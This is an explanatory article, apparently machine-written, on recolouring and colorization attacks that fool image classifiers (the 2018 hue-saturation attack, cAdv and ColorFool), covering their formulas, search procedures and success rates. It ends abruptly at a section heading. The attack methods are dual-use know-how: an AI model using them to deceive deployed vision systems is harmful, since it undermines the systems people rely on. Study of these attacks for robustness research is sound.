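# Region-aware recolouring and colorization attacks on image classifiers

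## How a change of colour can mislead an image classifier

A recolouring attack changes the colours of a photograph so that an image classifier labels it wrongly, while a person still sees a believable picture of the same thing. An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that uses the numbers stored for each pixel to score every label it has ("frog", "truck", "lakeside") and returns the label with the highest score. It may rely on colour more than people do. If nearly all the frogs in the training photographs were green, green colouring may raise the score for "frog", and the classifier may label a violet frog a bird, though a person would still recognise it as a frog.

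The earliest attack of this kind, from 2018, shifts every colour in the picture by the same amount. The four later attacks most relevant here (cAdv, ColorFool, Adversarial Colour Enhancement and Natural Color Fool) control the resulting colours more carefully.

### Small changes and believable changes

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong answer. Much of the research on such inputs concerns pixel-bounded attacks, which limit how much the altered image may differ from the original. A colour image normally stores three whole numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue (RGB), each between 0 and 255, and the most common limit caps the change in each number. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for asking people whether adversarial images look altered, targets a classifier trained to withstand changes of up to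 4 in each of these numbers.

A pixel of light blue sky might have the red, green and blue values (120, 170, 220). If each value can change by at most 4, the red value must stay between 116 and 124, and hardly anyone would notice the difference. Repainting the sky a dusky pink, (230, 170, 190), raises the red value by 110, more than twenty-five times that limit, across the whole top of the picture. But skies do turn pink, so a viewer who never saw the original has little reason to object.

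An unrestricted attack drops the limit. It does not keep every pixel close to its original value, but tries to keep the image natural-looking. How natural is a matter on which authors differ:

- Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any picture at all, provided that human judges agreed unanimously that it showed a bird or that it showed a bicycle. With no original to stay close to, only people could settle the right label.
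- *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) describes large and visible changes that leave a person's reading of the picture intact.
- Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Color Fool*, require the altered image to be natural, and hold that people should not notice the change.
- Fazlija and colleagues turn that last demand into a test. People must give the altered picture the same label as the original, the model must get it wrong after getting the original right, and people's average rating of how modified such pictures look must stay within a small margin of their rating for real photographs.

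A violet frog passes the bird-or-bicycle kind of test with ease (it is unmistakably a frog) and would probably fail the last one.

The case for dropping the limit on pixel changes is that a real adversary has no reason to respect it. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the American standards institute, describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples. Attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using optimisation. These edits did not involve recolouring, but they were also made without regard to pixel limits.

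### What the attacker knows, and how papers count success

In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's parameters and gradients. A gradient gives the direction in which to change each adjustable number to lower the right label's score fastest, so the attacker can improve the image step by step without guessing. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access. Some black-box attackers can still send images to the model and see its answers, perhaps hundreds of times. Others cannot query the model while preparing the image, so they usually craft the image on a substitute model that they can inspect. Transfer is the success of an adversarial image on a model it was not made for.

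The success rate is the share of attacked images that the model gets wrong, which can include images it already got wrong before the attack. Yuan and colleagues ran the 2018 attack with a network called ResNet-18 as the substitute. It misled ResNet-18 on 93.4% of the images and a second network, VGG-19, on 46.9%. But VGG-19 already misclassified 11.4% of the unaltered images (its clean error), so up to 11.4 of the 46.9 percentage points may not be due to the attack. *SCOOTER* excludes any image that the model misclassified from the start. In *ColorFool*, Shahin Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019) count an attack as successful if the model's answer changes, whether or not the first answer was right. An unaltered image then adds nothing to the success rate, but a recolouring that happens to correct a mistake counts as a success. Rates from different papers are therefore not directly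 comparable, and a transfer rate of around 20% is hard to interpret without the clean error.

### The hue-saturation attack

The 2018 attack by Hosseini and Poovendran, in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, started from a finding in psychology. When people name an unfamiliar object, they rely on its shape more than on its other features, a tendency known as shape bias. A truck in the wrong colour is still a truck, so a classifier that has learned what trucks are should still recognise it.

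To change colour and leave shape alone, they converted each image from RGB to HSV, a description of colour by hue, saturation and value. Hue is a position on the colour wheel, running from 0 to 1 through red, orange, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta and back to red. Saturation runs from 0 (grey) to 1 (as vivid as possible). Value stands for brightness and equals the largest of the red, green and blue numbers. Perturbing the hue and saturation of each pixel separately would have produced visible noise, so they used one pair of random shifts, δH and δS, for the entire image:

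new hue = (old hue + δH) mod 1

new saturation = old saturation + δS, cut off at 0 and 1

new value = old value

The attack searches for a harmful pair of hue and saturation shifts by trial and error, with at most 1,000 trials per image, and stops at the first version that changes the model's label. The hue shift can take any value on the colour wheel. The saturation shift is drawn from an interval that starts at zero width and widens steadily, reaching ±0.5 about halfway through the trials, so washed-out and garish versions appear only after milder ones have failed. Because the search needs only the model's label, it is a query-based black-box attack.

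Hosseini and Poovendran tested recolouring on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs (32 by 32 pixels) of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. The accuracy of a network called VGG16 fell from 93.6% to 5.7%, counting an image as misclassified if any of up to a thousand recolourings caused an error. Most of the drop came from repeated attempts, since a single random change of hue was enough for only a little over 14% of the images.

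Two other networks in the same experiment help to explain the weakness. The first, which Madry and colleagues had trained to resist small pixel changes, did hardly better, with accuracy falling from 87.3% to 8.4%. Resistance to changes of a few grey levels evidently gives little protection against a change of hue. The second was a VGG16 trained on randomly colour-shifted copies alongside the originals. It kept 69.1% accuracy under attack, though its accuracy on ordinary images fell by a few points to 89.9%. Varying the colours in training thus removed much of the weakness, which is consistent with the idea that the ordinary network had relied on colours that happened to be regular in its training data. This does not prove that the retrained network had learned shape instead. Hosseini and Poovendran doubted that it had, and expected other changes that preserve the object to mislead it just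 as well.

The attack's weakness is that it shifts every hue in the picture by the same amount. Suppose a photograph shows a person on a lawn under a clear sky, with hues of about 0.05 for the skin, 0.30 for the grass and 0.58 for the sky. A shift of one third of the wheel takes them to 0.38, 0.63 and 0.91, which makes the person green, the lawn blue and the sky a strong pink. The pink sky might be plausible on its own, but the green skin and blue grass would not. Skin, grass and sky each look natural only within a narrow band of hues, so any sizeable shift is likely to spoil at least one of them. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues make this objection and add that even small shifts can give plainly unnatural colours. The raters recruited by Fazlija and colleagues judged such images, on average, to be probably modified.

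An unnaturally coloured image can still meet Hosseini and Poovendran's formal definition, which requires only that a person recognise the same object. They kept the saturation shift small to make the results look natural, but their method contains no information about which hues suit which objects.

### Keeping light and dark in place

A hue shift can also change how bright an object looks, even when its value in HSV stays the same. Pure yellow, (255, 255, 0), and pure blue, (0, 0, 255), both have the maximum value because each contains a 255, but yellow looks far lighter. Changing a yellow object to blue can therefore weaken or even reverse its contrast with whatever is next to it.

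The Lab colour space avoids this by using a separate number, L, for lightness as people perceive it, from 0 (black) to 100 (white). Pure yellow has an L of about 97 and pure blue about 32. The other two numbers describe the colour, with a running from about −128 (green) to 127 (red) and b from about −128 (blue) to 127 (yellow). Lab is also roughly uniform, meaning that steps of equal size look about equally large from any starting colour, unlike in RGB.

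An attacker who changes only the a and b colour channels, as ColorFool does, leaves the black-and-white version of the photograph unchanged. Outlines, shading and most texture are differences between light and dark, which is why people can easily recognise what a black-and-white photograph shows. The shapes should therefore stay visible however odd the colours become.

The principle holds exactly only for colours that a screen can show, and these fill only part of the box defined by the ranges of L, a and b. If a pale grey wall has L = 90 and a = b = 0, and a is raised to 100, the standard conversion to RGB gives a red value more than two and a half times the most a screen can emit. If the program cuts the red off at its maximum, the result is a hot pink of roughly (255, 122, 231). Converting that back gives an L of about 70, so the wall has become much darker even though only a was changed.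 The same thing can happen in ColorFool, because its last step forces every pixel into the permitted range. The risk is greatest when light surfaces are pushed towards vivid colours, and there is hardly any when the changes are muted.

### Finding the sky and the skin

Recolouring in Lab keeps the shapes in place but can still turn people green. To avoid this, the attacker needs to know what each part of the picture shows. Semantic segmentation labels each pixel with the kind of thing it shows, such as sky, water or person. This produces a mask for each kind of thing, so a program can recolour the pixels under one mask and leave the rest unchanged.

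Networks learn to do this from photographs that people have outlined by hand. ColorFool and Natural Color Fool both rely on a collection called ADE20K. *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) describes its 20,210 training images, 2,000 validation images and 3,000 test images, all outlined by a single expert annotator. The annotations use thousands of category names, many of them rare, so for their benchmark Zhou and colleagues kept the 150 categories that cover the most area, which together account for 92.75% of all pixels. Of these, 35 are "stuff" without a definite shape (sky, wall, road) and 115 are separate objects (car, person, table).

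In the masks from the best network that Zhou and colleagues tested, about 81% of pixels have the right label. When the annotator redid 61 images six months later, 82.4% of pixels got the same label as before, so some of the remaining error comes from the categories themselves. The network is most accurate on sky, buildings and roads, and least accurate on small things such as trays, blankets and glasses. That suits a recolouring attack fairly well, because a misplaced edge in the sky would show over a large area, while a tray in the wrong colour may not matter. But in one of the repeated images the annotator called the same surface "snow" the first time and "ground" the second, and an attack that gave it colours suitable for ground could turn a snowfield brown.

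Even a perfect mask only shows where a region is. It can outline a lawn, but it does not specify whether the lawn's colour may change or which greens or yellows would look natural. To determine this, an attack needs a colour prior, a rule or learned model that specifies which colours are believable for a region. The designers of every later attack therefore had to decide both where in the picture colour may change and what it may change to.

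## cAdv: steering a colorization network towards a wrong label

A colorization network adds plausible colours to a greyscale image. Some of these networks also accept guidance from a user, who places a few coloured dots on the picture. The network then spreads each colour over the area where it seems to belong. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) uses such a network in an attack called cAdv. The attack discards a photograph's colours and has the network supply new ones, while an optimiser adjusts the dots until a classifier returns a wrong label that the attacker chose in advance. The colour prior is therefore a learned model, so rules such as "lawns are green" don't have to be written by hand.

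### How the colorization network fills in colour

cAdv uses the network that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2017) presented in *Real-Time User-Guided Image Colorization with Learned Deep Priors*. It takes three inputs, each the same height and width as the picture:

- the L channel, which is the photograph in black and white;
- the colour hints, which give values of a and b at a few chosen pixels and zero everywhere else;
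- a mask, which marks the pixels that carry a hint.

The mask is needed to distinguish a grey hint from a pixel with no hint, because both are encoded as a = b = 0.

The network outputs a and b for every pixel, and the program combines them with the original L. Lightness therefore stays the same, except where colours that a screen cannot show are clipped. Clipping is probably a smaller problem here than in an attack that changes a and b freely, because the network's later layers receive the lightness directly, and lightness limits how vivid a colour can be.

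Zhang and colleagues trained the network on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories. They separated each photograph into lightness and colour, gave the network the lightness plus a few of the true colours as simulated hints, and penalised it for the difference between its colours and the real ones. Each picture had seven or eight hints on average. In 1% of cases, the network received the true colour of every pixel to teach it to copy the colours it was given.

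It copies well but not perfectly. With the true colour supplied at every pixel, the output still had a typical error of about 3 levels on the scale from 0 to 255. With no hints at all the error was about 15 levels, not much better than the 18 or so for a picture left grey. (That comparison is a little unfair to the network, since a red shirt coloured a perfectly believable blue counts as a large error.)

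Hints can also spread too far or not far enough. In one example, the colour that a user chose for a pair of jeans spread into the background. In another, a green hint on the right of the picture failed to reach the left. The network also follows strange hints as readily as sensible ones. Three green dots on an actor's face turned his face green. This matters for the attack because the network does not guarantee natural colours. It predicts them where there are no hints, but a hint can override them.

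People can often spot the network's colorized images even when there is no attack. Zhang and colleagues showed people a real photograph and a colorized version for one second each, and asked which was the fake. A perfect imitation would fool them half the time. The network's images fooled them 18.6% of the time without hints, and 30.0% of the time when a novice had spent a minute adding hints from a palette of suggested colours.

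To make that palette, the network produces a probability distribution over colours at each pixel, which cAdv also needs. Many objects have no single right colour. If a shirt in a black-and-white photograph might be red or blue, a network trained to minimise squared error does best by predicting a dull colour in between. *Colorful Image Colorization* (2016), on which the later network builds, avoided this by dividing colours into bins and assigning each bin a probability. It also gave rare colours more weight during training, because walls, clouds, dirt and pavement make muted pixels far more common than vivid ones.

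The 2017 network keeps the bins but not the extra weight. It divides the plane of a and b into squares 10 units wide and uses the 313 that contain displayable colours. For each pixel, a side branch predicts a probability for every square. A pixel in foliage might have most of its probability in a few neighbouring greens, while one in a parrot's feather might have it spread across red, blue and yellow. The main branch predicts a single pair of a and b values, which gives the pixel's final colour. cAdv uses the main branch to recolour the picture and the side branch to decide which colours to leave alone.

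### Changing the weights or changing the hints

C denotes the colorization network and θ its weights, the millions of numbers fixed by training. H denotes the hints, M the mask, F the classifier under attack, and t the label the attacker wants. The attack is targeted, meaning it succeeds only if F predicts t.

The quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy loss J, which for a single target label is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that F assigns to it. If the classifier gives "tench" (a freshwater fish) a probability of 1%, the loss is 4.61. At 90% it is 0.11. Bhattad and colleagues tried two ways of lowering it:

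change the weights: θ* = arg min over θ of J(F(C(L, H, M; θ)), t)

change the hints and mask: H*, M* = arg min over H and M of J(F(C(L, H, M; θ)), t)

Here "arg min" means the values that make the loss smallest. The formulas differ only in what the optimiser may touch.

Changing the weights is the easier optimisation, but it gives unrealistic colours. Training set the weights so that the network coloured grass green and skin in skin tones. The attack readjusts them using a loss that depends only on the classifier's output, so there is no penalty for a purple face. Each step that raises the probability of "tench" can erase some of what the network learned about natural colour, and after enough steps its colours are fitted to that one classifier.

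When the attacker changes the hints and mask instead, Zhang and colleagues' network weights stay fixed. The program repeatedly colours the picture, runs the classifier, and follows the gradient back through both networks to adjust the hints slightly. This requires white-box access to the classifier. The attacker can still choose odd colours, but the colorization network spreads them smoothly, tends to stop at the edges of objects, and fills areas without hints with ordinary colours, so the results look much more natural. Bhattad and colleagues used this version for cAdv.

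### Choosing which colours to keep

Freezing the weights does not settle where in the picture the colours may change. A road is nearly always grey, so a pink road would look wrong however smoothly the pink was applied, whereas an umbrella can be almost any colour. cAdv tries to find the colours that are hard to change without anyone noticing, and places hints there that pull the network back towards the original. It does this in five steps:

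1. Smooth the a and b channels of the original photograph, so that specks of stray colour do not matter.
2. Sort the pixels into 8 clusters by their values of a and b.
3. Compute the entropy of the colorization network's distribution at each pixel.
4. Average the entropy over each cluster and rank the clusters.
5. Sample hints, in their true colours, from the k clusters with the lowest average. The default is k = 4 and 50 hints.

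The sorting uses K-means, a standard method. It starts here with 8 trial centres in the plane of a and b, assigns each pixel to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average of its pixels. It repeats these last two steps until the groups stop changing.

Entropy measures how widely a distribution is spread. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …), in units called nats. Suppose that at one pixel, on a road, the network gives 0.98 to a grey bin and 0.02 to a brownish one:

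−(0.98 × ln 0.98 + 0.02 × ln 0.02) = 0.020 + 0.078 = 0.098 nats

At another pixel, on an umbrella, it gives 0.5 to red and 0.5 to blue:

−(0.5 × ln 0.5 + 0.5 × ln 0.5) = 0.693 nats

The road has lower entropy than the umbrella, so hints will keep the road near its original grey, leaving the attack to recolour the umbrella. If all 313 bins were equally likely, the entropy would be ln 313, or 5.75 nats.

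Real entropies at the low end are higher than in this example because Zhang and colleagues trained the network on targets that spread each true colour over the ten nearest bins, with weights that fall off with distance. A network that reproduced such a target exactly, with no uncertainty about the colour, would typically have an entropy of about 1.3 nats. This is not a problem for cAdv, which uses entropy only to rank the clusters.

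A more serious limitation is that entropy doesn't depend on how different the possible colours are. Splitting the probability equally between two neighbouring shades of green gives 0.693 nats, the same as splitting it equally between red and blue. Foliage with many equally likely greens could therefore have a higher entropy than a car that is either white or red, even though repainting the foliage purple would look far stranger than repainting the car.

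The clusters also need not match objects, because K-means uses only the colours of pixels, not their positions or what they show. If a photo shows a man in a blue shirt under a blue sky, the shirt and the sky may fall into one cluster, and the sky will mostly determine the average because it has far more pixels. If the network is confident about the sky, the cluster ranks low and the shirt is protected too, although a shirt could be any colour. The opposite mistake is worse for the attacker. If the man's face is much the same colour as a large painted wall behind him, and the network has no firm prediction for the wall, the cluster may rank high, so that the face gets no hints at all. cAdv has no special rule for skin, and it does not use semantic segmentation, which would have separated the face from the wall.

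The hints also do not lock a colour in place, even where the clusters match the objects. Fifty hints cover a tiny part of a photograph with tens of thousands of pixels. The network spreads their colours to the surroundings but does not copy them exactly, and a hint elsewhere can affect the area whose colour they were meant to hold. The optimiser can change the hints too, because they are part of H. They start at the true colours but can drift away if this makes the target label more likely. A larger k ties more of the picture to its original colours but gives the attack less freedom.

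A low-entropy cluster differs from a protected region, which has fixed colours or a permitted range that an attack can check every pixel against. In cAdv, the attacker can make the road more likely to stay grey, but the method never checks whether it did.

### Results on ImageNet

Bhattad and colleagues tested the attack on photographs from ten ImageNet classes, always with a wrong label as the target. In the white-box setting, the attacker found hints that produced the target label for 99.7% to 100% of the photographs, even with their lightness held fixed.

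The attack was much less successful when transferred to other networks. Images made on ResNet50 succeeded 28.56% of the time on DenseNet121 and 31.00% on VGG19, so most of them depended on something particular to ResNet50.

Besides clean error, cAdv's colorization network may inflate those rates, because it changes every image's colours a little even before optimisation begins. A useful baseline would be the error of DenseNet121 and VGG19 on the same photographs after colorization with true-colour hints and no attack. The near-perfect white-box figures don't need this correction, since hitting one particular wrong label out of 1,000 by accident is very unlikely.

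The paper also applies the method to image captioning, using photographs from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes with written descriptions. Because a captioning model returns a sentence rather than a label, the attacker needs a loss that measures how far the model's output is from the desired caption, but the rest of the method can stay the same. The recoloured images misled captioning models too, which suggests that the weakness is not confined to classifiers. Bhattad and colleagues also report that the attack still works after JPEG compression and against an adversarially trained model, and that people found its images photorealistic.

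### Classes tied to colours

One explanation in the cAdv paper for why changing colour alone can fool a classifier is that classifiers link certain classes with certain colours. In one case, the attack turned a grey road blue, and the classifier labelled the car on it a tench. If this explanation is right, the classifier associated blue with water, and water with fish, and gave the background more weight than the car.

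The attack on the colorization network's weights offers some evidence that the classifier links certain colours with certain classes. This version does not require realistic colours, so the optimiser can use whichever colours help most. Bhattad and colleagues observed that the resulting colours often resembled those common in pictures of the target class, as one would expect if the links exist. But a resemblance is easy to see once a person knows the target label, and a handful of striking pictures does not show how often such a link causes the misclassification.

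The success rates are also weak evidence that the attack works through learned links between colours and objects. Targeted pixel-bounded attacks succeed almost every time on undefended networks in the white-box setting too, without introducing any visible blue, because an optimiser with full access to a classifier has many ways to fool it. Transfer rates are better evidence, and they suggest that such links are not the main reason the attack works. ResNet50, DenseNet121 and VGG19 normally learn from the same ImageNet photographs, so all three should link blue surroundings with fish, and one might expect more than about 30% of the images to transfer if the attack relied mainly on such links. This is not conclusive, because an optimiser that stops as soon as ResNet50 gives the wrong answer may produce images that only just fool it.

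Later experiments have tested the role of colour more directly. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one kind of information at a time and measured the loss of accuracy. (A CNN, or convolutional neural network, applies small filters across the whole picture; ResNet50 and VGG19 are of this type.) They used 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 broad categories, and twenty people did the same task after seeing each picture for a fifth of a second. The share of the original accuracy that remained was:

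| | In greyscale | With fine local shapes scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 99.9% | 76.3% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 92.4% | 27.6% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.8% | 61.8% |
| MobileNetV3 | 85.9% | 21.7% |
| CLIP (trained on pictures with text) | 98.4% | 75.8% |

The classifiers use colour more than people do, but not very much. An ordinary ResNet50 loses under 8% of its accuracy without colour and over 70% without local shapes. In further tests on standard photograph collections, accuracy almost vanished when colour was the only information left. Burgert and colleagues mostly chose pictures that a ResNet50 classified with high confidence, so removing colour might reduce accuracy more on harder photographs. They also found that classifiers depended much more on colour in most of the medical image collections they tried.

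In their breakdown by class, the ImageNet classes that depended unusually strongly on colour included sunglasses, ladles, coffeepots and chains, none of which has a typical colour in the way that a lemon does. This does not fit well with the simple form of the explanation, in which each class has its own typical colour. Perhaps the useful colour information comes from the surroundings, or from the contrast between metal and what is next to it.

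A classifier that copes well with greyscale images could still do badly on wrongly coloured ones, because a blue road may provide some evidence of water while a greyscale road provides none. Burgert and colleagues also tested wrong colours by swapping the colour channels at random, and the pattern across their collections was broadly the same as for greyscale. Arbitrary wrong colours therefore seem to do limited damage, and an attack needs to find the harmful ones. This agrees with the hue-saturation attack, which owed most of its success to repeated attempts.

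Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026), in *The Confusion is Real*, come closest to testing the link itself. They studied which classes a ResNet50 confuses when trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, and concluded that it used seasonal colours to tell trees apart. When they turned maple leaves green, some predictions changed to oak, the class that the new colour suggested. However, the test was small, and maples and oaks already look alike, so the result may not extend to classes as different as cars and fish.

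In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026) covered about half of the object in each of 80 ImageNet photographs with stripes. The stripes were black, a colour from the object, or a colour from the scene around it. People did worst with the scene colours, at 85.5% correct against 87.4% for black. Older CNNs such as ResNet and VGG did worst with black stripes and best with scene colours. King and colleagues take this to mean that colours from the context help these networks recognise objects. If so, colouring a road blue uses the same effect to mislead a network. But black stripes also make harsher edges than stripes that match the scene, which could account for some of the difference. Most of the transformers they tested, a newer type of network, behaved more like people.

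A network can also contain information about an object's typical colour when the picture has no colour. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) tested this by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict an object's usual colour from the internal features of larger networks given only greyscale images. The layers that were better for recognising the object also tended to be better for predicting its colour. However, the cAdv explanation requires the network to use this information when choosing a label, which these tests do not show.

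These experiments make it likely that colour links exist and that an attacker can exploit them, most easily between classes with similar shapes. The experiments give little reason to think that such links account for most of cAdv's success.

### Colour edges without brightness edges

The paper's other explanation is that in most photographs, brightness changes where colour changes. A red car, for example, differs from the road in brightness as well as colour. cAdv changes a picture's colours but not its lightness, so it can create a boundary between two colours on an evenly bright surface. If such boundaries are rare in nature, the classifier will have had little training on them and may respond erratically.

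The colorization network can produce colour edges where the grey image has no edge. When Zhang and colleagues gave it a plain grey square with one red hint and one blue hint, it produced a seam between the two colours, and the seam's sharpness depended on which colours were used. They also state that in natural images colour "almost never" changes without a change in lightness, which the explanation assumes.

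That assumption is disputed. Hansen and Gegenfurtner (2009), in *Independence of color and luminance edges in natural scenes*, measured edges in 708 photographs of subjects such as foliage, fruit, snow and man-made objects. They found that edges where colour changed but brightness did not "were not rarer than pure luminance edges". Most edges combined both kinds of contrast, but the strengths of the two were almost independent. The mutual information between brightness and colour edges, a measure of how much knowing one helps to predict the other, was between 0.07 and 0.08 bits. For comparison, the heavily overlapping signals from two of the three types of colour receptor in the human eye shared 4.30 bits.

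Zhou and Mel had earlier reached the opposite view, that most edges show up in brightness and colour adds little. *How redundant are luminance and chrominance information in natural scenes?* calls the literature on this point "contradictory". Part of the disagreement may come from the pictures. Hansen and Gegenfurtner worked with calibrated photographs converted to the responses of human receptors, and they fault some of the earlier studies for using uncalibrated JPEG files. But classifiers learn from uncalibrated JPEG files, so the statistics of ImageNet would be more relevant for explaining cAdv than those of either collection. Hansen and Gegenfurtner's result also depended somewhat on how they calculated colour. With a simpler formula, the shared information rose to 0.31 bits for red–green edges and 0.60 bits for yellow–purple ones, which is still low.

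The edge explanation may not require rarity. Le (2020), in *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks*, gives evidence that standard networks such as VGG-16 and ResNet do not reliably detect edges independently of colour. A filter in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the red, green and blue values, so its response to the boundary of a car depends on the colours on each side. Swapping the two colours reverses the sign of the response. Le argues that this failure to learn edges independently of colour partly explains why networks do badly on negatives and colour-shifted pictures. On that view, cAdv can disturb a classifier's information about shape even at the image's original edges, where the lightness has not changed and a person sees the same outline.

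The hue-saturation attack changes equal colours in the same way, so it cannot create a new colour edge on an evenly coloured surface such as a plain wall. It still misled an ordinary network on nearly every image, so a recolouring can succeed without such edges. They may still help cAdv. This could be tested by comparing two sets of recolourings with equally large colour changes, one with new colour edges between equally bright areas and one without.

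## ColorFool: fixed skin, limited sky, water and vegetation, free colour elsewhere

cAdv relies on a colorization network to keep colours believable and on the classifier's gradients to find harmful ones. ColorFool uses neither. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues wrote rules by hand for which regions may change colour and in which direction, and their attack tries random colours within those rules until the classifier's label changes.

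The rules restrict colour changes in four kinds of region where a viewer would notice odd colours: people, vegetation (such as grass and trees), water (seas, rivers, lakes, swimming pools) and sky. People keep their original colours. Vegetation, water and sky may change within limits, and everything else, such as walls and curtains, may take any colour.

### The steps of the attack

1. A segmentation network trained on ADE20K gives each pixel one of 150 labels. From these the program makes masks for person, vegetation, water, sky and the remaining regions.
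2. The program converts the photograph from RGB to Lab and finds the smallest and largest values of a and b in each protected region.
3. On trial n, out of at most N, it draws a random shift in a and a random shift in b for each kind of region, within the permitted range.
4. It multiplies the shifts by n/N and adds them to every pixel of the region.
5. It puts the regions back together, converts the picture to RGB and forces every value into the range from 0 to 255.
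6. It sends the picture to the classifier. If the label differs from the label of the original photograph, the attack stops. If not, the program returns to step 3 with the next n.

For a single pixel, steps 3 and 4 amount to this:

new (L, a, b) = old (L, a, b) + (n/N) × (0, shift in a, shift in b)

ColorFool shifts the colour of every pixel in a region by the same amount, so a patchy lawn stays patchy. As with the hue-saturation attack, an evenly coloured wall stays even, and new colour edges can appear only where two masks meet. The method also works at any image size, because each region's shift is one pair of numbers regardless of how many pixels the region has.

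The factor n/N keeps the colour shifts small in early trials. On trial 50 of 1,000, the program applies only a twentieth of the shift it drew, so if a slight change is enough to fool the classifier, the attack will usually make only a slight change. The hue-saturation attack does not scale its hue shifts this way and can turn a lawn blue on its first trial.

### What the range table permits

Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues took their idea of natural colours from earlier work on colorization, in which people had suggested colours for objects in greyscale pictures. Their table of ranges is hard to read at first because it lists permitted shifts, which depend on the photograph, and not permitted colours. With "min" and "max" for the smallest and largest values in the region, it comes to this:

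| Region | Shift in a | Shift in b | Colours after a full shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0 | 0 | unchanged |
| Vegetation | −128 − min a to −max a | −min b to 127 − max b | a at or below 0, b at or above 0 (green to yellow) |
| Water and sky | −128 − min a to −max a | −128 − min b to −max b | a and b at or below 0 (green to blue) |
| Everything else | −127 to 128 | −127 to 128 | any |

For vegetation, the lower limit on the colour shift moves the region's smallest a value to −128, the end of the scale, and the upper limit moves its largest a value to 0. Any shift between these limits keeps the whole region on the green side of neutral.

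Suppose a lawn has a from −40 to −10 and b from 15 to 50. The permitted shifts are then:

in a: from −128 + 40 = −88 to 10

in b: from −15 to 127 − 50 = 77

If the program draws (−60, 40) when n/N is 0.1, the lawn moves by (−6, 4). Its a values now range from −46 to −16 and its b values from 19 to 54, which is a slightly stronger green. The same draw on the last trial would move it by the full (−60, 40). A typical grass pixel, with RGB values (87, 131, 46), would then have negative red and blue values, which the program would clip to zero. The result would be (0, 147, 0), a green that few lawns have. The table therefore controls which side of neutral a colour falls on, but hardly how vivid it is. Only n/N limits vividness, and only if the attack succeeds early.

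The rule for skies also allows some unnatural colours and excludes some natural ones. A light blue sky of (120, 170, 220) has an a of about −3 and a b of about −30. A permitted shift of (−37, 20) would make it turquoise, roughly (0, 185, 182), which would look very odd over a city. The dusky pink of (230, 170, 190), seen at sunset, has an a of about 25, so the rule excludes it. The rule for vegetation similarly excludes the colours of autumn leaves.

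ColorFool's rule for people is stricter than it needs to be. A mask for a person normally includes the clothes, so ColorFool leaves a shirt unchanged even though shirts can be almost any colour. If a person fills the whole frame, the attack has nothing to recolour and cannot succeed. Otherwise, recolouring only the surroundings can still change the label. In one photograph in the ColorFool paper, it changed the classifier's label from "suit" to "racket".

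### Regions that start outside their range

When a region's original colours all lie within the natural range, scaling the shift cannot take them out of it, because zero shift and the full shift are both permitted and every fraction of the full shift lies between them.

This fails when the region starts outside. Deep blue skies often do, surprisingly, because strong blues lie slightly on the red side of neutral in Lab. The blue (60, 110, 190) has an a of about 10. If that is the largest a in the sky, every permitted shift in a is −10 or lower, and a shift of zero is no longer among them. For a drawn shift s in a, the sky's largest a on trial n is:

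10 + (n/N) × s

With s = −50, the sky reaches the permitted range once n/N is 0.2, but with s = −10 it does so only on the last trial. Until then, the attack produces skies that are unnatural by the standards of its own table.

For a blue sky this hardly matters, since the colours lie between the original blue and a slightly greener one. A sunset is a harder case. If its a values run from 5 to 30 and its b values from 10 to 50, the shift must be −30 or lower in a and −50 or lower in b. Early trials leave most of the orange in place, while late ones replace it with a blue or green that may be plausible for a sky but clashes with a landscape in evening light. Starting outside the range also narrows the search, because the attack can only shift the colours in one direction.

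A few stray pixels are enough to cause this, because the limits depend on the extreme values in a region. If the mask for the lawn above also includes a red flower with an a of 50, the permitted range of shifts in a shrinks from [−88, 10] to [−88, −50], and every draw makes the whole lawn much greener. If the values of a in a region span more than 128 units, as they could with a vivid red flower at 80 among leaves at −50, the lower limit is above the upper one and no shift satisfies the table.

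Such stray pixels are probably common, because segmentation networks mislabel many pixels. The opposite error does more obvious damage, because any part of a face that the network misses counts as "everything else" and may take any colour. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space*, inspected ColorFool images by eye and noticed artefacts where the network had segmented the image badly. More often, they saw unrealistic colours on things for which ColorFool has no rule.

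### One shift for everything else

ColorFool restricts colour changes only in skin, sky, water and vegetation. It does not protect animals, fruit, roads or snow, so it may produce a green dog or a purple banana. How strange the result looks depends partly on whether the dog and its background change colour together.

The printed formulas suggest that all regions outside the four categories share one pair of colour shifts, because the shifts for protected regions carry a region index and the shift for the remaining regions has none. Read literally, the formulas let the whole attack adjust at most eight numbers, an a and a b shift each for vegetation, water, sky and the rest.

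Many photographs would not need all four rules. In a picture of an empty kitchen with no plants, none of them applies, and the attack gives the whole room a single tint, as a camera does when its white balance is badly wrong. This is about as simple as the hue-saturation attack, which adjusts two numbers, but a tint affects colours differently from a hue rotation. Adding a = 20 and b = 0 to every pixel turns white cupboards pinkish, while rotating the hue leaves white and grey unchanged.

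### Searching with labels alone

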